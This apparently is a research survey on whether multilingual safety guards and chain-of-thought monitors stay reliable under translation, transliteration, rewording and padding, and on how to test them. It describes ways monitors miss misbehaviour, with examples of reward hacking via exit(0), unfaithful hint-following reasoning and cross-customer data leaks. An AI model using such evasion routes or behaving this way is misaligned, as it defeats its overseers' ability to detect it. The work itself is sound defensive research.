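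Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. Anyone who tests a guard on MultiJail using the labels from the English originals will count some correct verdicts as misses.

Native speakers also examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a request for someone's US Social Security number, which has no equivalent in some countries. Zhang and colleagues treat culture as a plausible cause of some outliers, and a sample of 30 prompts can't support a stronger claim. A foreign concept also doesn't necessarily change the correct verdict.

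Testers could avoid foreign concepts by adapting prompts to each culture, but this makes the prompts harder to compare across languages. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate training prompts and then rewrite them with local slang, places and institutions. Native speakers scored the results from 0 (the safety label changed) to 2 (the label and meaning both stayed the same). Plain Arabic translations averaged 1.98, and the most heavily localised versions averaged 1.32. But *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of chat models' own safety, reports that localised prompts exposed failures that translated ones missed.

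### Consistent and wrong

Yang and colleagues define cross-lingual consistency as the share of prompts that a guard labels the same way in two languages. They measured it between English and seven other languages on XSafety, a multilingual safety benchmark. They trained their guard, MrGuard, on English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, but not on French, Hindi or Japanese. They report improved consistency, although they did not train for it.

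As with invariance in general, consistency alone can reward a useless guard. Take 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, each in English and Swahili.

| Guard | Harmful prompts caught, English | Harmful prompts caught, Swahili | Consistency | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Passes all harmless prompts and catches most harmful ones | 48 of 50 | 40 of the same 48 | 92% | 98% | 90% |

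The accuracy scores in *MrGuard* show the same problem in a real guard. Yang and colleagues used only XSafety's harmful topics and counted every prompt as unsafe, so false alarms were impossible. F1 is then 2r/(1 + r), where r is recall, and solving for r gives the approximate recall figures below. These figures also limit how consistent a guard can be across languages, because one that flags 80% of prompts in English and 50% in Hindi must label at least 30% of the pairs differently.

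| Guard | Recall, English | Recall, MrGuard's five training languages | Recall, French, Hindi and Japanese | Highest possible consistency between English and those three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 86% | 90% | 85% | 99% |
| GuardReasoner | 75% | 71% | 68% | 93% |
| DuoGuard | 61% | 50% | 45% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48% | 45% | 44% | 96% |
| WildGuard | 84% | 59% | 44% | 60% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 49% | 26% | 15% | 66% |

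Llama Guard 3 performs about equally well in every group of languages, but misses more than half of the prompts in each. WildGuard nearly matches MrGuard in English but catches only about half as many prompts as MrGuard in the three languages MrGuard wasn't trained on.

A guard that flags everything gets full marks for both consistency and recall on a test with only harmful prompts. Yang and colleagues also treated MultiJail as entirely unsafe, but in Zhang and colleagues' study GPT-5.2 rated 45 of its 315 English prompts as benign or mostly harmless. One of these asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. MrGuard's score on the English prompts implies that it passed only about 11 of them, so it must have flagged at least 34 of those 45. It doesn't simply flag everything, since it also had F1 scores of 87 to 93 on two datasets that Yang and colleagues divided into safe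 and unsafe prompts. But F1 doesn't show how often it flags harmless text.

### Guards in less common languages

Most multilingual tests use prompts, so there is less evidence on replies. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two guards with human labels on replies to 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen Guard matched the human labels on 100% of replies in Korean, 86% in both Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. Gemma Guard matched them on 88% in Korean, 80% in Bengali, 76% in Telugu and 64% in Swahili.

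The Swahili figure of 70% has a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. The comparison also favours Korean, because the labellers read all the replies in Korean, and GPT-5 had translated those written in other languages. An error in translating a Swahili reply could make the guard's correct verdict look wrong.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger comparison without human labels. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 945 replies in each language. They disagreed on 16.0% of the Javanese replies, 11.6% of the Bengali, 9.5% of the English and 7.6% of the Korean when judging whether each was safe. Even large general-purpose judges seem less dependable in Javanese, but English wasn't the easiest language for them.

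Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested their agent guards on translations of the 58 requests they had reworded. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed more verdicts than a change of spacing did. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no significant change in recall or false alarms, though Claude wasn't tested in Swahili or Amharic.

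The type of error varied by monitor. In Amharic, Nemotron Nano 9B lost 7.4 points of recall, while the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 blocked 5.0 points more harmless actions. A few requests accounted for much of the decline in performance. When a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris was in Turkish, TS-Guard blocked 92% of the agent's steps, up from 12%. Because there were so few requests overall, another set could give different averages.

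Translating the request also created a language mismatch, because the agent's reasoning often restated the request in English. Some guards changed more verdicts on the steps where this happened. An agent that reasons in English for a Turkish user would produce the same mismatch in ordinary use.

### Mixed languages and other alphabets

People who speak two languages often mix them, and many type languages like Bangla (Bengali) in Latin letters because the keyboard makes it easier. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested both habits in Bangla. It put 2,049 prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe, into three forms: Bangla script, Bangla script with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones, and Bangla in Latin letters.

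| Unsafe prompts passed as safe | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Mixing languages did little harm, but switching to Latin letters roughly doubled the misses of PolyGuard and IndicGuard. *IndicGuard* (2026) lists Bengali among its classifier's training languages, so training on a language doesn't guarantee that a classifier can handle it in Latin letters. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer prompts in Latin letters, possibly because it flags unfamiliar text more readily, but the miss rate can't show whether it does.

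Yang and colleagues found larger losses when they mixed one other language into English. Recall on MultiJail, inferred from their F1 scores, fell from 91% to 69% for WildGuard and from 77% to 30% for Aegis 2.0, but only from 68% to 63% for Llama Guard 3 and from 97% to 94% for MrGuard. The direction of mixing may explain part of the difference between the studies, since adding English to Bangla often gives a guard more words it can interpret, while adding Hindi to English leaves it fewer.

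### Training a guard in more languages

BanglaShield achieves very low miss rates with only 237 million parameters. Kabir and colleagues trained it on all three forms of each training prompt. As in Karne's experiment with indirect wording, the training set had harmful and harmless examples in every form.

Those rates are probably better than the guard would achieve on text from real users. Its training and test prompts came from the same six sources, and 576 of the 698 safe test prompts were customer complaints that Kabir and colleagues had generated from templates. A classifier could learn to mark complaints in that format as safe without learning much about harm. Latin-script text from real users also varies more in spelling than the output of the single model that produced the test set.

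Multilingual training doesn't always need much non-English data. MrGuard used about 6,000 non-English examples alongside 30,000 English ones. On RTP-LX, a set of prompts rated for toxicity, it reached an F1 of 91 in its training languages and 87 in French, Hindi and Swahili, which it hadn't trained on. Llama Guard 3 scored 46 in both groups.

Once trained, such a guard needs no extra step at run time. *Opir* (2026) describes small multilingual guards trained on translations into 23 languages, and chose its smallest base models to give answers in under 10 milliseconds. But *SEA-Guard* (2026), which covers eight Southeast Asian languages, advises against a 0.5-billion-parameter version because it may classify nothing as harmful. The 0.8-billion-parameter model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) still scored 86.1 on PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual benchmark built largely from translated English prompts,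 so size isn't the only factor.

Most of this training still depends on translation, but earlier in the process. PolyGuard's developers machine-translated their data to cover 17 languages, while Llama Guard 4 trained on both expert-written and translated examples, according to *SalamahBench* (2026). *CultureGuard* (2025) describes checking for mistakes by translating each example back into English and seeing whether an English guard still gives it the original label. This can catch a translation that turns a harmful request into a harmless one, but it can miss a stilted sentence that no native speaker would write, because that may translate back perfectly.

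### Translating into English first

An operator can also keep the English guard unchanged and translate its input into English, which requires no labelled data in the other language. But the guard can't detect harm that the translation omits. If the translator preserves the harm in 90% of harmful texts and the guard catches 90% of those, together they catch 81%.

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built such a system for 132 languages from a small translation model and a 3-billion-parameter guard. It was 97.2% accurate on English text and 70.4% accurate across all the languages. They traced low scores in several languages to failed translations. The test texts were machine translations of English, which should be easier to translate back than slang or dialect, so accuracy on real messages could be lower.

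The translation step also cancelled out X-Guard's accuracy advantage over Llama Guard 3 8B. In English, X-Guard's accuracy was 97.2% and Llama Guard's was 92.4%. Across seven other languages that Llama Guard supports, X-Guard averaged 78% and Llama Guard 79%. X-Guard did better in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, and worse in French, Italian and Spanish.

With better translators, translating text into English before classifying it can work better than classifying the original. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta, compared the two approaches for toxicity detection, using posts and comments that people had written and labelled. Translating first gave a higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages than any available classifier that hadn't trained on similar data. Against classifiers that had, it did better in only three of seven. The count of 13 may be slightly too high, because the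 study took the best of many combinations of translator and classifier. When both approaches used the same multilingual classifier, translating first still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

These were small toxicity classifiers, not guard models built on large language models, so the exact counts may not carry over. Guard models could plausibly follow the same pattern, in which labelled examples in the right language usually help more than a translator, and a translator helps more than a classifier trained on something else.

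Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text online, where translators are best and multilingual guards are already strongest. An operator who lacks a good guard for Amharic may not find a good translator for it either.

Chat models used as translators also sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. Those messages are the most important ones for the guard to check, so an operator should at least send refused messages for review. Further training on translation reduced refusals in the Meta study, but it could lower detection accuracy in languages with little data.

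Translation also delays the verdict. A guard can output a single word, but a translator must first write out the whole text. At 100 tokens a second, translating a 500-token reply takes five seconds. This matters little for overnight review but a great deal when a guard must approve each reply before the user sees it. Upadhayay and Behzadan limit the delay by detecting the language first and sending English text straight to the guard.

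## Chain-of-thought monitors when the reasoning is reworded, lengthened or in another language

Researchers test chain-of-thought monitors on reworded or translated reasoning in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some rewrite or translate a finished transcript. The model has already acted, so if the rewrite keeps the meaning, the correct verdict stays the same and any new error comes from the monitor. Others have the model reason again, in another language or after more training. The new reasoning may omit something the original stated, and the model may also behave differently.

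Suppose the coding agent plans to call exit(0) so that its tests appear to pass. If someone translates the plan into French and the monitor misses it, the fix is a monitor that handles French better or a translator. If the agent reasons in French from the start and never mentions exit(0), no reader of that reasoning could catch the plan. Recall falls in both cases, but a better monitor helps only with the translated plan.

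### Rewording a finished text

A direct test of rewording would run the same monitor on labelled reasoning before and after it was reworded. The closest result is from *A False Average*, mentioned earlier, in which two language models did poorly at judging cheating solutions with reworded reasoning. That result covers only the reworded versions, so it doesn't show how much of the weakness came from the rewording.

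Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared original and reworded text directly, but on a different task. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models. The first describes another model's activations in English, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description. Denamganaï tested whether a monitor reading these descriptions could tell true statements about a conversation from false ones, and used a monitor reading the conversation itself as an upper bound.

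The main test used 96 real conversations with chatbots. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of single aspects, such as what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. The monitor had to pick out the true account. A second round replaced the true account with a paraphrase and left the false versions and the conversation unchanged.

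Some accounts can be guessed without any evidence, because the rivals share traces of editing. Denamganaï therefore also gave each monitor the evidence from a different conversation and called the resulting AUC its floor. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers,

(AUC − floor) / (1 − floor).

| Monitor and what it reads | AUC (floor), original wording | Gain | AUC (floor), paraphrase | Gain |
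|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, conversation | 0.999 (0.603) | 99.7% | 0.965 (0.575) | 91.8% |
| Language model, generated description | 0.615 (0.563) | 12.0% | 0.591 (0.533) | 12.5% |
| Similarity score from the same autoencoder, description | 0.526 (0.424) | 17.8% | 0.421 (0.410) | 2.0% |
| Similarity score from another autoencoder, description | 0.445 (0.323) | 18.1% | 0.721 (0.699) | 7.3% |
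| Linear probe, activations | 0.658 (0.586) | 17.3% | 0.587 (0.565) | 4.9% |

The language model reading the conversation remained accurate, but its error rate rose more than the AUCs suggest. It named one account per line-up, and a wrong choice in a full line-up of eight rivals still scored 0.44. An AUC of 0.965 therefore means it chose wrongly about 6% of the time, up from about 0.2%. The paraphraser may have caused some of those errors, although the same model and one other had checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning.

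The similarity scores and the probe lost most of their gain, and what remained was too small to distinguish from zero. They had apparently been matching the wording of the true account more than its claims. The language model that read descriptions kept its small gain, but with 96 conversations, the difference between its gain and theirs could also be due to chance.

The fourth row shows why the floor matters. After the paraphrase, that monitor's AUC rose from 0.445 to 0.721, but its gain over the floor fell. The floor rose even more than the AUC because the paraphrased account now stood out from the eight competing accounts, which still resembled each other.

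Matching accounts to conversations is much easier than catching misbehaviour, because anyone can check the true account against the conversation, while a monitor may have to infer an intention that the reasoning only implies. The ceiling scores are also partly a result of the test's design, since Denamganaï discarded rival accounts that a judge reading the same conversation did not reject. The experiment is fair evidence that a paraphrase does not mislead a capable language model when the model can see the relevant facts.

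In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested monitors on a service that reworded its own replies. An assistant handles requests from several customers and may leak one customer's data to another. The monitor can't detect this from a single transcript, because another customer's address looks as plausible as the right one. So it receives several runs of the same request, with the other customer's data changed each time. If the address in the reply changes too, the assistant has leaked data.

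The service also phrased its reply differently on every run. Xu measured the monitors' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean sessions approved. When Xu prompted seven monitors to compare only the stated value, their balanced accuracy was 88.4% with two runs and 99.8% with eight, about as high as theory allows. When Xu prompted them to block on any difference, it was 78.9% with two runs and 91.2% with eight. A monitor that applied this second instruction literally would block every reworded session and score 50%. Six of the seven ignored rewording anyway, but Qwen2.5-72B followed the instruction closely and scored about 55%. Because the problem was how it applied the instruction, an operator could fix it by specifying what to compare.

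### Taking out the telltale words

A monitor might catch bad plans mainly through phrases such as "under the guise of", which a more neutral writer would not use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 step-by-step action plans designed to make such phrases less useful. Half the plans are ethical and half unethical, and they cover five areas, including academia and cybersecurity. In one plan, a professor sets up a fair-looking grading process to raise the marks of chosen students. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict whether the plan will become unethical.

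The language model that wrote the unethical plans left many giveaways in them. The researchers first applied fixed rules that deleted clauses such as "presented as a fairness measure" and changed "paper trail" to "documentation". A language model then rewrote each step in the tone of the matching step from the ethical plan. If a rewrite changed more than 25% of the text, the researchers discarded it and replaced only the marked phrases.

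They used this rewriting to build the dataset and did not compare monitors' scores before and after it, so the benchmark doesn't show how much the telltale words had helped the monitors. The nearest evidence is that monitors did worse on plans whose steps each looked more innocent on their own, but those plans may also differ in what they propose, not just in wording.

In one published example, only 3 of 15 models flagged the professor's plan, even though it still describes a final review step as "framed as quality assurance", the kind of phrase the rules were meant to delete. This complicates the idea that monitors rely on such phrases.

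The rewriting also goes somewhat beyond benign paraphrase, because it deletes words such as "selectively" and "intentionally", which are evidence and not just tone. And because the researchers rewrote only the unethical plans, a trained classifier could learn to detect traces of the editing itself. Rewriting both kinds of plan would avoid this.

On a test with equal numbers of good and bad plans, a monitor that flags every plan gets an F1 of 0.667. GPT-4o scored 0.613 and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.455, both below that baseline. Gemma 3 27B reached 0.839 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.815, compared with 0.907 for people (after the researchers removed the weakest annotators).

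### Longer transcripts

Xu also lengthened the sessions from 2 turns to 64 by adding ordinary tool calls and results around the stated value. Each monitor still had a second run and a rule for comparing the two runs. Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5-72B had been nearly perfect on short sessions, but their balanced accuracy fell by up to 39 percentage points, to barely above chance. The other five monitors' accuracy stayed level or rose by up to 9 points.

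The average across the seven monitors declined smoothly with length, although no individual monitor followed that pattern. If two monitors lose 39 points and five lose nothing, the average falls by 11, and an operator might mistake that for a moderate weakness shared by all seven. The short-session scores did not distinguish the two that failed from the rest. Similarly, only the smaller of Google DeepMind's two prompted Gemini monitors, described earlier, did badly on long inputs.

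Xu's sessions were synthetic and contained no reasoning, and the monitor only had to find and compare one value. Finding misbehaviour in a long chain of thought could be harder, because it may require connecting remarks that are far apart. The models are also old by now, so the effect of length has to be tested on each monitor separately.

Longer text can also contain more evidence. In *PreAct-Bench*, Gemma 3 27B's average F1 rose from about 0.26 when it was given the first 40% of the steps before the open misconduct to 0.84 when it was given all of them. GPT-4o's unexpectedly fell from 0.79 to 0.61. Further steps of a plan add evidence, whereas padding only makes the existing evidence harder to find. The effect of padding is harder to predict for a language model than for a probe that averages over tokens, because a language model has no fixed rule for combining evidence.

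### Measuring monitorability

When the model itself writes something new, a tester needs a measure that covers both what the model writes and how well the monitor reads it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's behaviour. The paper gives the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French. Its reasoning contains all the necessary information, but the model is unmonitorable for a monitor that doesn't understand French.

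The score, g-mean², is the share of bad cases caught multiplied by the share of good cases passed. F1 doesn't work well for comparing models because it depends on how often each model misbehaves. The figures below follow from the definitions.

| Monitor | Share of cases that are bad | F1 | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 90% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 50% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Catches 99% of bad cases, flags 1% of good ones | 50% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
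| Catches 99% of bad cases, flags 1% of good ones | 1% | 0.66 | 0.98 |

If retraining reduces a model's misbehaviour from 50% of cases to 1%, the F1 of the monitor in the last two rows falls by a third, even though the monitor is as good as before. A monitor that flags at random with probability p has a g-mean² of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

G-mean² still depends on the threshold. In the opening example, where every score fell by 1 and recall went from 64% to 26%, g-mean² would fall from 0.61 to 0.26 even though the ranking of cases hadn't changed. A tester who sees such a fall should check whether the threshold is misplaced before concluding that the reasoning has become less informative.

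Guan and colleagues built three kinds of test, which differ in how they establish the right answer. An intervention test adds something to the prompt, such as a hint, and compares the model's behaviour with and without it. The monitor is told in both cases that the hint was present, so only the model's own text differs. A process test uses problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of a small number of theorems, and checks whether the monitor can find the theorem in the reasoning. An outcome test uses results that show how the model behaved. For example, a model that passes the tests for an impossible coding task must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

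A simpler approach needs no misbehaviour. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether the user could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer). They grade only the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems, where the model presumably needed to reason in writing.

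Reasoning in a different language from the prompt scores 0 for legibility, however clear it is. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers an English question about a triangle with a complete argument in German, which scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The rule is strict because a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language, and because the paper assumes that the user is the first person to check the reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the rule may not suit translation tasks or models that mostly reason in one language.

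*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-14B wrote only 2% of its reasoning in Swahili when a Swahili prompt told it to think in Swahili. Most of the models tested fell back on English. English reasoning may be useless to a Swahili speaker, and for that reader a legibility score of 0 is right. But English is the most convenient outcome for a company whose automatic monitor works best in English. A low legibility score therefore indicates that the language changed, and the operator needs a separate test to establish whether the monitor can still read the reasoning.

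All five models that Emmons and colleagues graded scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage. Small changes in these scores mean little, because the scores also depend on the grader. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader lowered the legibility of Qwen3 235B from 97.3% to 93.6%. When Emmons and colleagues rewrote finished reasoning in invented languages, in codes such as Base64, and in a mixture of languages, legibility fell to between 0 and 50%. They did not test whether the grader could find misbehaviour in the rewritten text.

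### Hints in thirteen languages

In *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The models reasoned afresh in each language. When a model gave the hinted answer, its reasoning did not honestly show that the hint was the cause in 95.9% of cases on average. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile when the language changes.

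An average over all the languages can't establish that, because the claim is about the gap between English and the rest, but it does limit how large that gap can be. If the 13 languages count equally and English is one of them, the English rate must be at least 47%, and it could be that low only if the other twelve were all at 100%. If the others averaged 97%, English would be at 83%. Onyame and colleagues also report that most combinations of model and language were close to the maximum, and their four published examples are in English. All this points to a general failure. They do find the worst results in languages with little training data, but differences between rates near 100% can be only a few points.

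Language had a clearer effect on the models' answers. With a more complicated hint, models working in less common languages switched to the hinted answer less often and to other wrong answers more often. The hint seems to have confused them as well as steered them. The rate of dishonest reasoning in those languages is therefore based on a different, smaller set of answers and is harder to compare with the English rate.

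The complicated hint is itself a problem because it gives the correct answer as the letter for (K + Q) mod 4, with A=0, B=1, C=2 and D=3, but doesn't define K or Q. Onyame and colleagues attribute 67% of the failures to invented or adjusted procedures. For instance, Qwen3-32B worked out that the answer was A, then made up reasons to set both K and Q to 1, and answered C.

But the hint has a natural reading, which is to continue the mapping through the alphabet so that K is 10 and Q is 16. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and 2 stands for C. Claude Haiku 4.5 found this reading on its first attempt, then tried three others and settled on C because two of the four readings gave that answer. Some of what looks like manufactured justification may be an honest struggle to interpret an unclear instruction.

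Qwen3-32B also wrote openly that it was applying the hint. Its reasoning distorts how it reached C, but a monitor checking only whether the hint influenced the answer could easily detect that it did. The 95.9% figure is therefore not the rate at which monitors would miss the hint's influence, and that rate could be far lower for invented procedures like this one.

The example from gpt-oss-120b is harder for a monitor. The model dismissed the hint as nonsense in its reasoning and chose A, but gave C in its final reply. A monitor that reads only the reasoning has nothing to flag. This is a good reason to give monitors the reply as well, so that they can at least detect the mismatch.

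As in the planted-cue test at the start of the report, the model might have given some of the hinted answers anyway, in which case it is honest not to mention the hint. To isolate this, Denamganaï built matched cases in which the same hint pointed either to an answer the model adopted because of it or to the answer the model already preferred. The model replied with a single letter, so the two transcripts looked alike, and telling them apart required a run without the hint.

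In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot compared hinted answers with such a baseline on 11 models. Models followed simple hints without admitting it at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate. Onyame and colleagues found dishonest reasoning with both kinds of hint, which can be consistent with Dhoot's result if models rarely follow complicated hints. For example, a model that follows a complicated hint in 3% of cases, and hides the influence in 95% of those, has a very high rate of dishonesty by Onyame and colleagues' count, but dishonest hint-following makes up less than 3% of all its answers.

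### Do answers depend on the reasoning in every language?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models use their written reasoning, which matters even before a monitor is involved. They had models solve school maths problems in 11 languages, changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning, and asked for the answer again. If a model repeats the changed number, its answer depends on the written reasoning.

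| Model | Planted number repeated, English | Planted number repeated, ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 46–71% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 28–63% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 40–61% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 33–65% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 7–56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 3–10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 2–20% |

DeepSeek distilled the first five models from R1. R1-Qwen-32B's answers depended on its written reasoning much less in English than in any other language, and R1-Qwen-14B showed the same pattern more weakly. In the remaining models, English wasn't unusual. These results don't support the idea that reasoning outside English is less connected to the answer, and in two models they suggest the reverse.

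A model's reliance on its reasoning only partly helps monitoring. A model that repeats a wrong number may be using its reasoning, or it may be too weak in Swahili to notice the mistake. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models had seen the problems in training, which would let them answer without using the reasoning.

Another of their experiments comes close to separating how well a model writes reasoning in a language from how well it reads it. They gave R1-Qwen-14B reasoning that it had produced in one language and had it answer the question in another. Its accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40% when the reasoning was in Telugu, and its accuracy on Telugu questions rose to 87% when the reasoning was in Chinese, so the Telugu reasoning evidently contained less of what the model needed.

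They then machine-translated the reasoning into English before giving it to the model. The model usually got more answers right from English translations of Swahili and Telugu reasoning than from the originals. Translation can't add missing steps, so part of the problem must have been that the model read those languages poorly. A monitor could have the same difficulty, and translating the reasoning first might help, though detecting bad intent in reasoning is a different task from using it to solve a maths problem.

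Making a model reason in the user's language so that local staff can check the reasoning can also reduce its accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues started Qwen3-14B's reasoning with a Swahili sentence, the Swahili share of the reasoning rose from 2% to 96%, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 48% to 24%.

### After further training

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of work by Guan and colleagues, reports that monitorability rose early in two large reinforcement-learning runs and then stayed roughly level. Two runs is a small sample, and OpenAI does not rule out a decline with much more training, but the result is reassuring about the kind of training that produces today's reasoning models.

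The length of the reasoning mattered more. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, so an operator who lowers a model's reasoning effort to save money can weaken a chain-of-thought monitor without changing any weights. OpenAI found that a smaller model at high effort could nearly match the ability of a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though at a higher total cost. Training a model to reason more briefly does not always make it harder to monitor, according to the study of efficient reasoning training described at the start of the report.

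There is little evidence on distillation. OpenAI's own models tended to be more monitorable than the outside models it tested, which included a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. That comparison doesn't show the effect of distillation, which would require comparing the student with its teacher or with the same base model before distillation. Zhao and colleagues' distilled Qwen models differ mainly in size. In English, the share of planted numbers they repeated fell from 56% at 7 billion parameters to 12% at 32 billion. A larger student may rely less on what it writes, or it may be better at catching an obvious error.

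Quantization could affect monitorability in the same two ways, by changing the reasoning the model writes or how much the model depends on it. The reinforcement-learning results don't show whether it does, because rounding the weights is a different kind of change from training them.

When a model's reasoning is too short or vague to monitor, an operator can ask the model follow-up questions. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them questions such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint they had been given, then gave the monitor the reasoning this produced. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. Giving the monitor only the follow-up answer, without the reasoning, helped less.

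## How to test whether a monitor is invariant

To test a monitor for invariance, a developer gives it the same cases before and after a routine change and compares the verdicts. A verdict may differ because the monitor is fragile, because a paraphrase or translation changed the meaning, or by chance, and the test has to distinguish these causes.

The idea comes from software testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), which first circulated as a technical report in 1998, proposed a way to test programs when nobody knows the correct output. A tester who can't check a program's value for the sine of 0.7 can still check that the program gives the same value for π − 0.7. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that tests language models in a similar way. Testing a monitor requires both of the kinds of CheckList test described in *Multimodal Deep Learning*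 (2023): those that change the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, and those that change it in a way that should move the answer in a known direction.

### Choosing the change and checking the labels

The test should use a change that will occur in deployment, such as the company's own 4-bit build of the model or French text from the translation software it has bought.

If the change alters the text, people who know the language should label the new versions without seeing the monitor's verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used a strict form of this check in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, which tests whether language models that judge agent transcripts change their verdicts when someone rewords the safety policy they apply. Three annotators compared each reworded policy with the original on six points, including the strength of its prohibitions and the exceptions it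 allowed. A rewrite passed only if all three found all six points unchanged. About 97% passed the first time, and the researchers replaced the rest.

Even a few bad translations can make a monitor look worse than it is. Native speakers rated roughly 4% of MultiJail's translations poor or unintelligible. If 4% of 300 harmful transcripts lost their harmful meaning in translation, a perfect monitor would seem to miss 12 of them.

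Checking only the changed verdicts can bias the result. If a tester discards badly translated cases from the harmful transcripts the monitor stopped catching, but doesn't check the ones it started catching, the count of losses falls while the count of gains stays the same, and the monitor looks steadier than it is. The tester should decide the rule for discarding cases before scoring and apply it to every case.

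Long transcripts need more checking than short replies. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from RAND that rewords, reformats, lengthens and shortens test cases, and lets a person accept, edit or reject each result. Reviewers accepted the short replies unchanged, but when the tool edited agent transcripts so that the agent broke a rule, they had to correct 14 of 16, mainly because the editing model's own safety training interfered.

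### A worked design

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou and colleagues added fixed text before or after each of 600 stored replies instead of rewriting them. Half of the replies were harmful and half were refusals. A program confirmed that every byte of the original reply was still there. Five of the additions changed only the tone, for example with a disclaimer, and made no new claim. These five kept the content the same by design, so any change to a correct verdict was an error.

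Eight judges scored each reply with and without the added text: two guard models, three general chat models, GPT-4o-mini under two sets of grading instructions, and a simple keyword filter. The tone-only additions flipped 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini under one set of instructions and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4. They flipped at most 0.6% for every other language-model judge.

Two people then checked 145 cases from the whole experiment and found that the content had survived in all of them. They confirmed that 90 of 100 changed verdicts were the judge's mistakes. The other ten involved replies that the source dataset had labelled as refusals although they contained usable harmful content, so this design still depends on correct labels. It also can't test paraphrase or translation, because those alter the reply itself.

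Scoring each case in both its original and altered forms shows whether the verdict changed. Dev and colleagues' tool instead reports how often a judge labels the altered case correctly, so a judge that was wrong about the original fails the paraphrase test even if its verdict is the same for both.

The test also has to count cases where the monitor gives no readable verdict. When Weng and colleagues reworded the policy, Gemini 3 Flash changed 7.6% of its readable verdicts beyond what chance explained. If every unreadable answer counted as a change, the figure would be 26.6%.

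### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often a monitor changes its verdict when shown the same input again. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four language-model judges compare pairs of replies ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The share of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences when a server processes several requests together, but didn't test this. The paper recommends at least five runs.

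Those judges were choosing the better of two replies, a task that may produce more close calls than giving a safety verdict. A tester therefore has to measure the floor for the specific monitor and cases being tested.

Subtracting the floor can reverse which monitor looks more stable under rewording. In Weng and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts when the policy was reworded, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 4.3%. But GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% when the policy was unchanged, compared with 0.7% for Claude. Rewording therefore accounted for about 1.1 points of GPT-5.4-mini's changes and 3.6 points of Claude's.

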